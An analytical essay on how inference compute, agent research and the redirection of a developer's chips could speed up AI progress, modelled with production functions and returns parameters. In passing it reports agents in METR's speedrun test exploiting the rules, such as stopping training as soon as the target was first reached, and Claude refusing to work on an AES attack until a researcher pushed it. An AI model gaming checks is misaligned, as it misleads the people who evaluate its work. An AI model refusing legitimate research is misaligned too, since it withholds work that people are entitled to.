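*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. The limit on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, was 10 million tokens per attempt instead of the usual 1 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, it was 5 million instead of 64,000.

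Scores on both kept rising well past the usual token budget, as did scores on cybersecurity tests and on TerminalBench, where models work at a computer's command line. Extra tokens helped less on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical answers). At large budgets, newer models scored higher and solved harder tasks, so the value of long reasoning seems to grow as models improve.

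The best way to divide a budget also varied by task. Separate attempts worked best on questions that need only a written answer and worst on tasks where the model changes files or a running system as it works.

The largest budget in these tests was 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, over a thousand times as many, so the curves don't reach the number of tokens a developer has already used on one problem.

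### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people by "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and worse value above it. The measure works only while returns to spending on agents fall faster than returns to spending on people. An agent that did better than a human at every budget would have no horizon.

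METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. After interviewing two of the leading contestants, METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction takes about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. It then started agents from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 on inference and GPU time over five days.

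GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved about 4 percent for $10,000.

The two older models levelled off almost at once. The newer ones kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling added only about as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, a thousandfold increase in spending, which is about ten doublings, would add about ten times as much as a single doubling.

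The horizon depends heavily on the estimate for people. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if 1 percent cost them $10,000, but $120 if it cost them $1,000. METR also measured experiments and reasoning together, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. It expects a more efficient setup to lower the cost but probably not raise the maximum speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the results leave out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since.

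Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, explains why returns might fall so steeply. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so a larger budget produces many easy solutions and then achieves little more.

### What the results of 2026 cost

The best-documented case is an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the scheme. Recovering a key from HAWK's smallest version was expected to take 2^64 operations. The attack reduced this to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. One agent rejected the central idea too early, but another found a way to use it. The researcher who guided them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

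The same model improved the best attack on a version of AES weakened to use 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. In October, an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, disproving a widely used conjecture about the problem's difficulty. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the core discovery took 14 million output tokens, with no human input.

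The table compares these results with OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes and the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The HAWK and AES costs come from Anthropic, and the others are calculated. The lower figures use GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, which Willison used to value OpenAI's effort. The higher figures use $100, the AES project's total cost per million output tokens, which includes the cost of the text the agents read.

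| Result | Agents and time | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, core algorithm | Undisclosed | 14 million | $700–1,400 |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | About 740 million, at the Navier–Stokes rate | $37,000–74,000 |
| HAWK | Several agents, about 60 hours | Undisclosed | About $100,000 |
| AES with 7 rounds | About a week | 1 billion | About $100,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5–13 million |

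The Navier–Stokes cost range fits what OpenAI has said. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", and an R&D World headline gives $10 million. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each generated about 41 tokens a second, close to the 50 assumed earlier for a continuous stream.

The largest mathematical result came in November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers often called the most important open problem in mathematics. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not disclose the computing power used. The proof's length gives a weak lower limit. It has 17 million lines, according to Williams's *An Anthropic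 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). At a guess of 20 tokens per line, writing it out once would take 340 million tokens, and finding it presumably took many more.

The table includes only successes. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used on problems their models failed to solve, so the average compute per solution is higher than the table suggests. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems in its September effort. The 170 billion that did not go to Navier–Stokes produced one other reported solution, the Euler result.

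### A day of the fleet

OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $40 billion in August 2026, according to a press report quoted by Willison. That is roughly $110 million a day, a fair measure of what the serving fleet's work is worth to customers. One day's revenue would pay for 11 efforts the size of Navier–Stokes, at $10 million each, or 1,100 the size of HAWK. Thirty days of the fleet's work on a single problem would be worth $3.3 billion, which is 330 times the cost of Navier–Stokes, 33,000 times that of HAWK, and two to five million times that of the 3-SAT discovery.

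OpenAI could therefore keep serving its customers while settling a problem that had been open for about 90 years. It used 10,000 agents, and half of its fleet could probably have run at least ten times as many at the end of 2025. Redirection would matter for long reasoning only if the developer had a problem that needed hundreds of times more inference than this one, or hundreds of worthwhile problems to work on at once.

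### Compute, models and the choice of problem

A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the 3-SAT result, because any large developer could have afforded 14 million tokens years earlier. Either earlier models could not find the algorithm or nobody had set them to work on it in the right way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes a team of 64 GPT-5.6 Sol agents that finished in one hour in July, although they had been told to work for at least eight hours before giving up.

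Better models account for much of the progress. OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on August 28 and started the effort four days later, after seeing a sudden jump in the model's abilities. By contrast, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked on a related problem with Claude and Codex for almost a year before their August breakthrough, according to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. They solved a different version of the Euler problem, so the two efforts were not a direct race.

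*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, a LessWrong post analyzing METR's data, supports the same conclusion. It caps spending on each task at a fraction of what a person would cost. Even with a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models can do doubles about every three months. Sam Altman has bet that OpenAI could redo the Navier–Stokes proof at a hundredth of the cost by September 2027. If he is right, a year of model improvements will help as much on that problem as a hundredfold increase in spending.

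People also chose the problems well. OpenAI turned to the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions, after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. It moved its agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made that problem look promising. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack did not need fundamentally new mathematics because it extended well-known tools that nobody had yet used in this way. Claude at first refused to work on AES, insisting that improvement was impossible. A researcher's blunt messages telling it to look for hard, publishable results helped more than extra tokens would have.

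Better software can also improve results with fewer tokens. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored about three times as high, with a sixth of the output tokens, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old context.

Compute did matter in the hardest case. Navier–Stokes took about a hundred times as many agents as the Euler problem, even though the agents already had the Euler solution to work from. Most likely, a model has to be good enough before large amounts of compute help at all, and more compute then lets it solve problems somewhat harder than those it can solve with little.

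### Answers a machine can check

Long reasoning helps most when a program can check the answer. The developer can then run thousands of attempts and discard the failures with almost no effort, and an agent that learns its answer was wrong can try something else. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Mathematicians can now get this kind of check by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Nobody could quickly read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the day after Alpöge announced it. Ordinary written proofs take longer to judge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* explains that when the company ran a model on ten research problems for a challenge called First Proof, correctness was hard to establish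 without expert review.

The two cryptography results cost about the same to find, but the AES attack was much harder to check. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered a key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If a redirected fleet started 1,100 projects of this size a day, and one in ten produced a plausible result that took as much work to check as the AES attack, checking one day's output would take about 220 researcher-months.

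Some AI research is easy to check. An agent that rewrites a kernel can compare the new version's output and speed with the old one's. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten its production kernels this way. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut serving costs by 20 percent, enough for the same chips to do a quarter more work. METR expects some improvements to inference, the later stages of training, and methods for getting better work from existing models to be easy to verify too.

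Even good tests can mislead when agents make many attempts, because picking the best of several hundred variants selects partly for luck. In METR's experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until METR repeated the measurements. Other agents exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

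New pretraining methods are much harder to judge. METR notes that their true effect on a frontier model may not be visible until millions of dollars have been spent on training. There is no automatic test for which questions deserve study.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The argument is strongest for kernels and similar software, and weaker for pretraining, where each test needs its own chips. METR's small speedups are only weak evidence against it, because they came from models much older than the one that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

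## How large would the first jump in research speed be?

A developer that splits its fleet evenly between customers and development could roughly double its compute for experiments by redirecting the customers' half. It could increase its number of internal agents by a much larger factor, because they currently use so little of the fleet. How much faster research would go depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists have only begun to measure this.

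### Twice the experiments

If a share s of the fleet serves customers, development has the remaining 1 − s, and full redirection multiplies development compute by:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Redirecting all inference capacity would double research compute for a developer that uses half its fleet to serve customers. It would multiply research compute by only 1.37 at Anthropic, which likely used 27 percent of its fleet to serve customers in early 2026. If compute grew about fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has recently, the doubling would arrive without redirection in six months and the smaller gain in under three.

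Research speed would probably rise by less than compute. Inference Magazine quotes a guess by Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, that the company's Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If smaller increases follow the same pattern, research speed is proportional to compute to the power of 0.7. Doubling compute would then make research about 1.6 times as fast, and 1.37 times the compute would make it about 1.25 times as fast. Douglas made this guess offhand, about one laboratory, before AI agents did much of the research.

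### Eleven times the agents

Outsiders don't know how much compute internal agents use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on inference as a share of research spending and found none. Suppose that agents use 5 percent of the fleet and customers use 50 percent. If the developer gives all the freed chips to agents, their compute rises by a factor of:

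(5 + 50) ÷ 5 = 11

A sudden change could be large here, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that agents use 5 percent of the fleet. If they used 1 percent, the multiple would be 51, and if they used 20 percent, it would be 3.5. If agents used 5 percent but customers used only 27 percent, it would be 6.4.

Ordinary growth in agent use has recently been just as large. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. At that pace, an elevenfold rise takes about three months. In the example, though, development has half the fleet, so the number of agents could grow at most tenfold, and only if the developer took every chip from experiments and training. Redirection would let the developer run 11 times as many agents and keep all its experiments running.

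### How thinking and experiments combine

Economists describe the relationship between inputs and output with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

speed of progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the developer's algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, which matters for later growth but not for the first jump. F is research input, and it combines experiment compute K with cognitive labour L, the thinking done by people and agents:

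F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, more labour can largely make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps the result, however much of the other there is. Near 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

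Take equal weights, count today's compute and labour as 1 each, and multiply labour by 11 while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, both exponents in the formula are −1, and research input becomes:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 11) = about 1.8

The table gives the same calculation for other values of σ and other increases in labour.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 11 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
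| 2 | 1.46 | 4.7 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.3 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An elevenfold increase could raise research input almost fivefold or not at all. The range is far wider for a thousandfold increase, which would matter if agents could fully replace researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's inference compute could then do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

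The exponent λ lowers all these figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the stepping-on-toes parameter, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.7, multiplying research input by 3.3 would multiply the speed of progress by only 2.3. The *Athanor* agents' shared choice of training data suggests that duplication may be worse among copies of one model than among people.

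### People are labour too

Counting agents as all the labour overstates the gain, because the number of people would not change. Whitfill and Wu define labour as human researchers plus the number of AI copies, where each copy can fully replace a person, which today's agents can't do. If an hour of agent work were worth a seventh of an hour of human work, OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday would mean agents supply about 30 percent of the labour. Eleven times as many agents would then raise total labour only fourfold. Research input would rise by a factor of 2.25 at σ = 2, 2 at σ = 1 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

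Even that is generous, because simple addition assumes that agents can do any task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by people, so a shortage of human attention can hold up research no matter how many agents there are.

Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it was seeing, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Anthropic's staff had reported a gain of about fourfold from Claude Mythos Preview, so the threshold would be around fortyfold. The article considers that far too high and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

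If speed rises as a fixed power of labour, Anthropic's figure implies that 11 times as much labour would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, and Redwood's implies 2.8 times. Both are probably too high for redirection, which adds researchers rather than making each one faster. A researcher who works 11 times as fast can finish 11 steps in a row in the time one used to take, which 11 researchers at normal speed can't do.

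### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to keep costs down uses more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of the response reveals σ. If the wage doubles relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. The equation they fitted was:

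ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that thinking can readily replace compute. But the equation treats an operation in 2024 as equal to one in 2014, although models had become much larger. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, each experiment takes more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

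The estimates conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Operations became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of them per employee, as they would if compute could replace people. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute instead of hiring more people, as they would if more staff couldn't replace the experiments.

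Poor data weaken both results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some wage figures come from job advertisements.

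The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but compute eventually limits progress if the value is below 1. They also point out that adding the size of training runs should not have changed the first estimate if its equation was right, which is a reason to take the second version seriously despite its data.

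Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a developer could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, or use AI labour to make the trial cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey might not settle much. In the table above, doubling labour raises research input by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and 46 percent at σ = 2, and few managers could tell those apart. The difference is obvious at eleven times the labour. A developer would learn much more by giving a few teams ten times their usual agents for a month, and could do so without taking any capacity from customers. Ho and Whitfill likewise argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way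 to improve on weak evidence.

### The case for an experiment bottleneck

Budgets give some reason to think that experiments already limit research speed. Inference Magazine points out that experimental clusters cost billions of dollars a year, while a researcher costs between a few hundred thousand and a few million. If the researchers had too few ideas to keep the chips busy, the company could cheaply hire more of them. Douglas described colleagues with long lists of ideas they wanted to try. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

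In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) sets out, then answers, the economists' objection that limited compute would hold back research. Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7. If the elasticity between cognitive labour and compute in AI research is similar, even unlimited cognitive labour could speed up research only five- or sixfold with compute held fixed.

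Davidson gives several reasons to expect less of a limit in AI research. Estimates from factories mostly cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He also cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, given everything that abundant thinking could improve, and that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

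These arguments matter less for the first jump than for what follows. With equal weights and eleven times the labour, the factory estimate gives a speed-up of 2.5 times, and Davidson's range gives 2.9 to 3.3 times. Some of his reasons don't apply to redirection, because a developer that takes chips from customers gets more copies of its existing models rather than better ones.

Chan and colleagues argue that because progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers, ten times as many could plausibly speed it up a lot. Under the production function, the second claim doesn't follow from the first. At σ = 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research input to 18 percent of its former level because chips sit idle, while ten times the labour multiplies it by only 1.8 because the number of chips is fixed.

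### Getting more from each experiment

Experiments would slow research less if agents could learn more from the same chips. Agents could do this by fixing bugs, stopping failed runs early or testing ideas on smaller models, and the savings from any of these could be as large as the gain from redirection itself.

Suppose bugs ruin a quarter of all experiment compute. If agents caught every bug before the run began, the developer would have a third more compute for useful experiments, nearly as much as Anthropic could have gained in early 2026 by cutting off every customer. Or suppose four in five experiments fail, and agents learn to recognise the failures halfway through. Stopping those experiments then would save 40 percent of the compute, so the developer could run 1.67 times as many. These shares are illustrative, since developers don't publish how much compute they waste.

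Some evidence suggests that agents already help with failed runs. OpenAI reports that its agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

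Better judgement about which experiments to run would help even more. Inference Magazine, which otherwise expects compute to hold agents back, accepts that a superhuman ability to predict experimental results would overcome this limit. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. That is a real advantage, but far from enough to skip most experiments.

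Running smaller experiments could save the most compute, but these savings are also the most uncertain. If a test at a tenth of the usual size is just as informative, the developer can run ten times as many. However, Douglas warned that changes that help a small model can hurt a large one. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the methods, but small tests may become less informative as the largest models grow. Davidson argues that progress has not slowed over the past decade even though companies have been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. This would be strong evidence against a bottleneck if the numbers were known, but Whitfill and Wu lacked the data and had to assume a constant ratio.

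All these savings take time to arrange. Davidson draws on the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that extra workers are of little use in a factory until managers reorganise production around them. Davidson thinks fast agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. Even a few weeks would use up most of a thirty-day shutdown, so a low σ is the safer assumption for a short redirection.

Some waiting for jobs to finish is also unavoidable, however many agents there are. If the agents in *Athanor* had thought instantly but run the same jobs, they would have finished only about 13 percent sooner. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more, which is longer than the shutdown.

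### Dividing the freed chips

A developer can split its compute between agents and experiments. Inference Magazine's case for running no agents depends on a sharp threshold, under which the developer should never use an agent whose ideas are 90 percent as good as those of the best human researchers but should start using one whose ideas are 105 percent as good.

Redirection lowers that threshold even for agents that only propose ideas. With twice the chips, the developer tries ideas it had previously ranked too low to test, and an agent's ideas only have to be better than those.

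The production function gives a rough guide to how best to divide the redirected capacity between agents and experiments. Suppose that, leaving aside final training runs, agents start with 5 percent of the fleet and experiments with 45 percent, and that redirection frees the other 50 percent. The table shows how much research input rises, again assuming equal weights and treating agents as the only labour.

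| σ | All to agents | All to experiments | 40% to agents, 60% to experiments | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.7, with all to agents |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.3, with 90% to agents |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5, with 40% to agents |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0, with 10% to agents |

If σ is near 0, a developer gains nothing by increasing only one input, so it should double both. As σ rises, it should give more to agents, because they start from a small base. A developer that doesn't know σ would do reasonably well giving agents 40 percent, which yields a gain of 1.7 to 3.1 times in every row.

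Equal weights probably favour agents too much. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, when a company divides its budget optimally, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity (the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent). They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute makes up the other two-thirds, and agents use a tenth of that compute, agents account for about 7 percent of research spending and experiments for 60 percent.

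With those shares and σ = 1, giving all the freed chips to agents speeds up research by only 17 percent:

11^0.067 = about 1.17

Giving all the redirected capacity to experiments speeds up research 1.57 times, and doubling both speeds it up 1.59 times. The 40 percent split is again a safe choice, at 1.5 times.

This version probably understates the value of agents. A company whose use of agents has just grown 100-fold in six months probably hasn't settled on the right budget for them, and it evidently expects more agents to be worth paying for. The truth probably lies between the two versions. For a developer that serves customers with half its fleet, a sensible division would then make research about 1.5 to 3 times as fast. With 27 percent of the fleet serving customers, the same calculations give about 1.2 to 2 times. Both ranges would be lower if work were duplicated, and higher if agents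 greatly reduced the compute needed for experiments.

The division of chips between agents and experiments would depend partly on the hardware, since inference-only chips suit only agents and older Hopper chips suit small experiments. Agents can also start sooner than experiments, so a developer could first give most of the chips to agents that check code and rank the waiting experiments, then move chips to the experiments as each site becomes ready.

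## Would the jump compound?

Cutting off customers might make a developer's research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. That gain could compound if the resulting discoveries let the same chips run more or better agents, which then make further discoveries. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

### The returns parameter

Economists describe this balance with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Software efficiency here means how much research work AI can do on a fixed set of chips. If agents do all the research, r determines whether progress speeds up:

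1. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run.
2. Discoveries have become harder, so doubling efficiency again in the same time takes 2^(1/r) times as many researchers.
3. The developer has twice as many. If r is above 1, that is more than it needs, and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, it has too few, and the next doubling takes longer.

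At r = 2, for example, the developer needs only 1.4 times as many researchers to keep up the pace, but at r = 0.5 it needs four times as many.

### Estimates and simulations

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of human researchers was growing. Software was probably improving faster, which implies an r above 1.

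Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues give wide 90 percent intervals for these estimates, 0.38 to 2.71, 0.73 to 2.09 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one subfield clearly had an r above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields.

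Chan and colleagues used the averages from those estimates, which give an r of about 1.39, to simulate progress after full automation. They assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, the recent pace for training. Each later doubling took 76 percent as long as the one before. In the simulation, progress was ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth at today's pace took about five weeks.

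That speed depends both on r and on an assumption about how much adding researchers speeds up progress. In the averages they used, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and Whitfill and Wu rule it out in their model. If doubling the researchers made progress only 1.6 times as fast and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

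Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations, varying their assumptions. They assumed that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

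Limits matter because r has to fall below 1 eventually, however high it starts. The estimates of these limits were mostly guesswork, based on interviews about how far AI could surpass the human brain's efficiency. One author later agreed that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of work in other sectors automated, the paper's simulation reached a singularity within six years, meaning that growth became infinite in the model. A developer that cuts off its customers weakens this loop, because it loses revenue that could have paid for more chips.

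### Why r may be misleading

The historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help large models much more than small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might keep finding better algorithms without having enough compute to benefit from them.

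Epoch AI also points out that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after pretraining. These estimates may also undervalue better researchers, since a huge number of mediocre ones might not be able to replace one genius.

A shortage of experiments raises the r needed for progress to keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu show that an r above 1 is enough only if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiment compute is also above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, their condition requires an r above 2, and all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below that. If the elasticity is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if past discoveries made new ones easier,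 in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a model's computing cost comes equally from two processes, and agents know how to improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the cost of that process to zero, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Kernels are a likely example because agents can easily test them, but a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast.

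### What redirection changes

Redirection gives a developer more researchers and experiments at the start, but it doesn't make discoveries easier to find, so r stays the same. The effect is clearest if agents already do all the research. The table uses Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 and, for comparison, an r of 0.7. In both cases, the first doubling takes 4.5 months at the normal pace, and redirection doubles research speed for one month.

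| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 123% | 76% |
| Software efficiency after a year, without redirection | 5.0 times the start | 13 times |
| Software efficiency after a year, with one month of redirection | 5.5 times the start | 19 times |

In both cases, the developer gets one month ahead of where it would have been and stays there, but how much its software improves in a month changes over the year. Just after the shutdown, its software is about 16 or 17 percent more efficient than it would otherwise have been. By the end of the year, that lead has shrunk to 11 percent at r = 0.7 but grown to almost 50 percent at r = 1.39.

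If the developer never gives the chips back to its customers, the result depends on r. At r = 0.7, the developer starts at twice its old pace, slows down as discoveries get harder, and returns to its old pace after about ten months. At r = 1.39, it is moving at more than five times its old pace after six months, although the redirected chips only make this acceleration happen sooner and don't cause it.

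One possible exception is that, if progress depends on scale-dependent algorithms, extra training chips let the developer benefit from algorithms that its old training runs were too small to use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability stops rising once algorithms outrun training compute, so it can't exceed the square of training compute. Doubling training compute would quadruple that limit, but only once.

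Retraining also limits how quickly gains can build on each other. Agents can start using a faster kernel the same day, but a better training method helps them only after the developer has trained a new model. At r = 1.39, the third doubling would take 2.6 months, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly giving an existing model further training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. In a thirty-day shutdown, most of the compounding would have to come from software improvements that don't need a new model.

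### Is progress already compounding?

Agents don't yet do all the research, so the feedback is weaker than in these examples. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that agents did 26 percent of its research and development work autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If that 26 percent took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

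Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback in today's partly automated laboratories. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and took r to be about 1. On those assumptions, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive:

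4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9 percent per point.

This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But the threshold is also uncertain. They assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list, from Epoch AI, is tenfold. A tenfold gain would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the reported gains would be enough.

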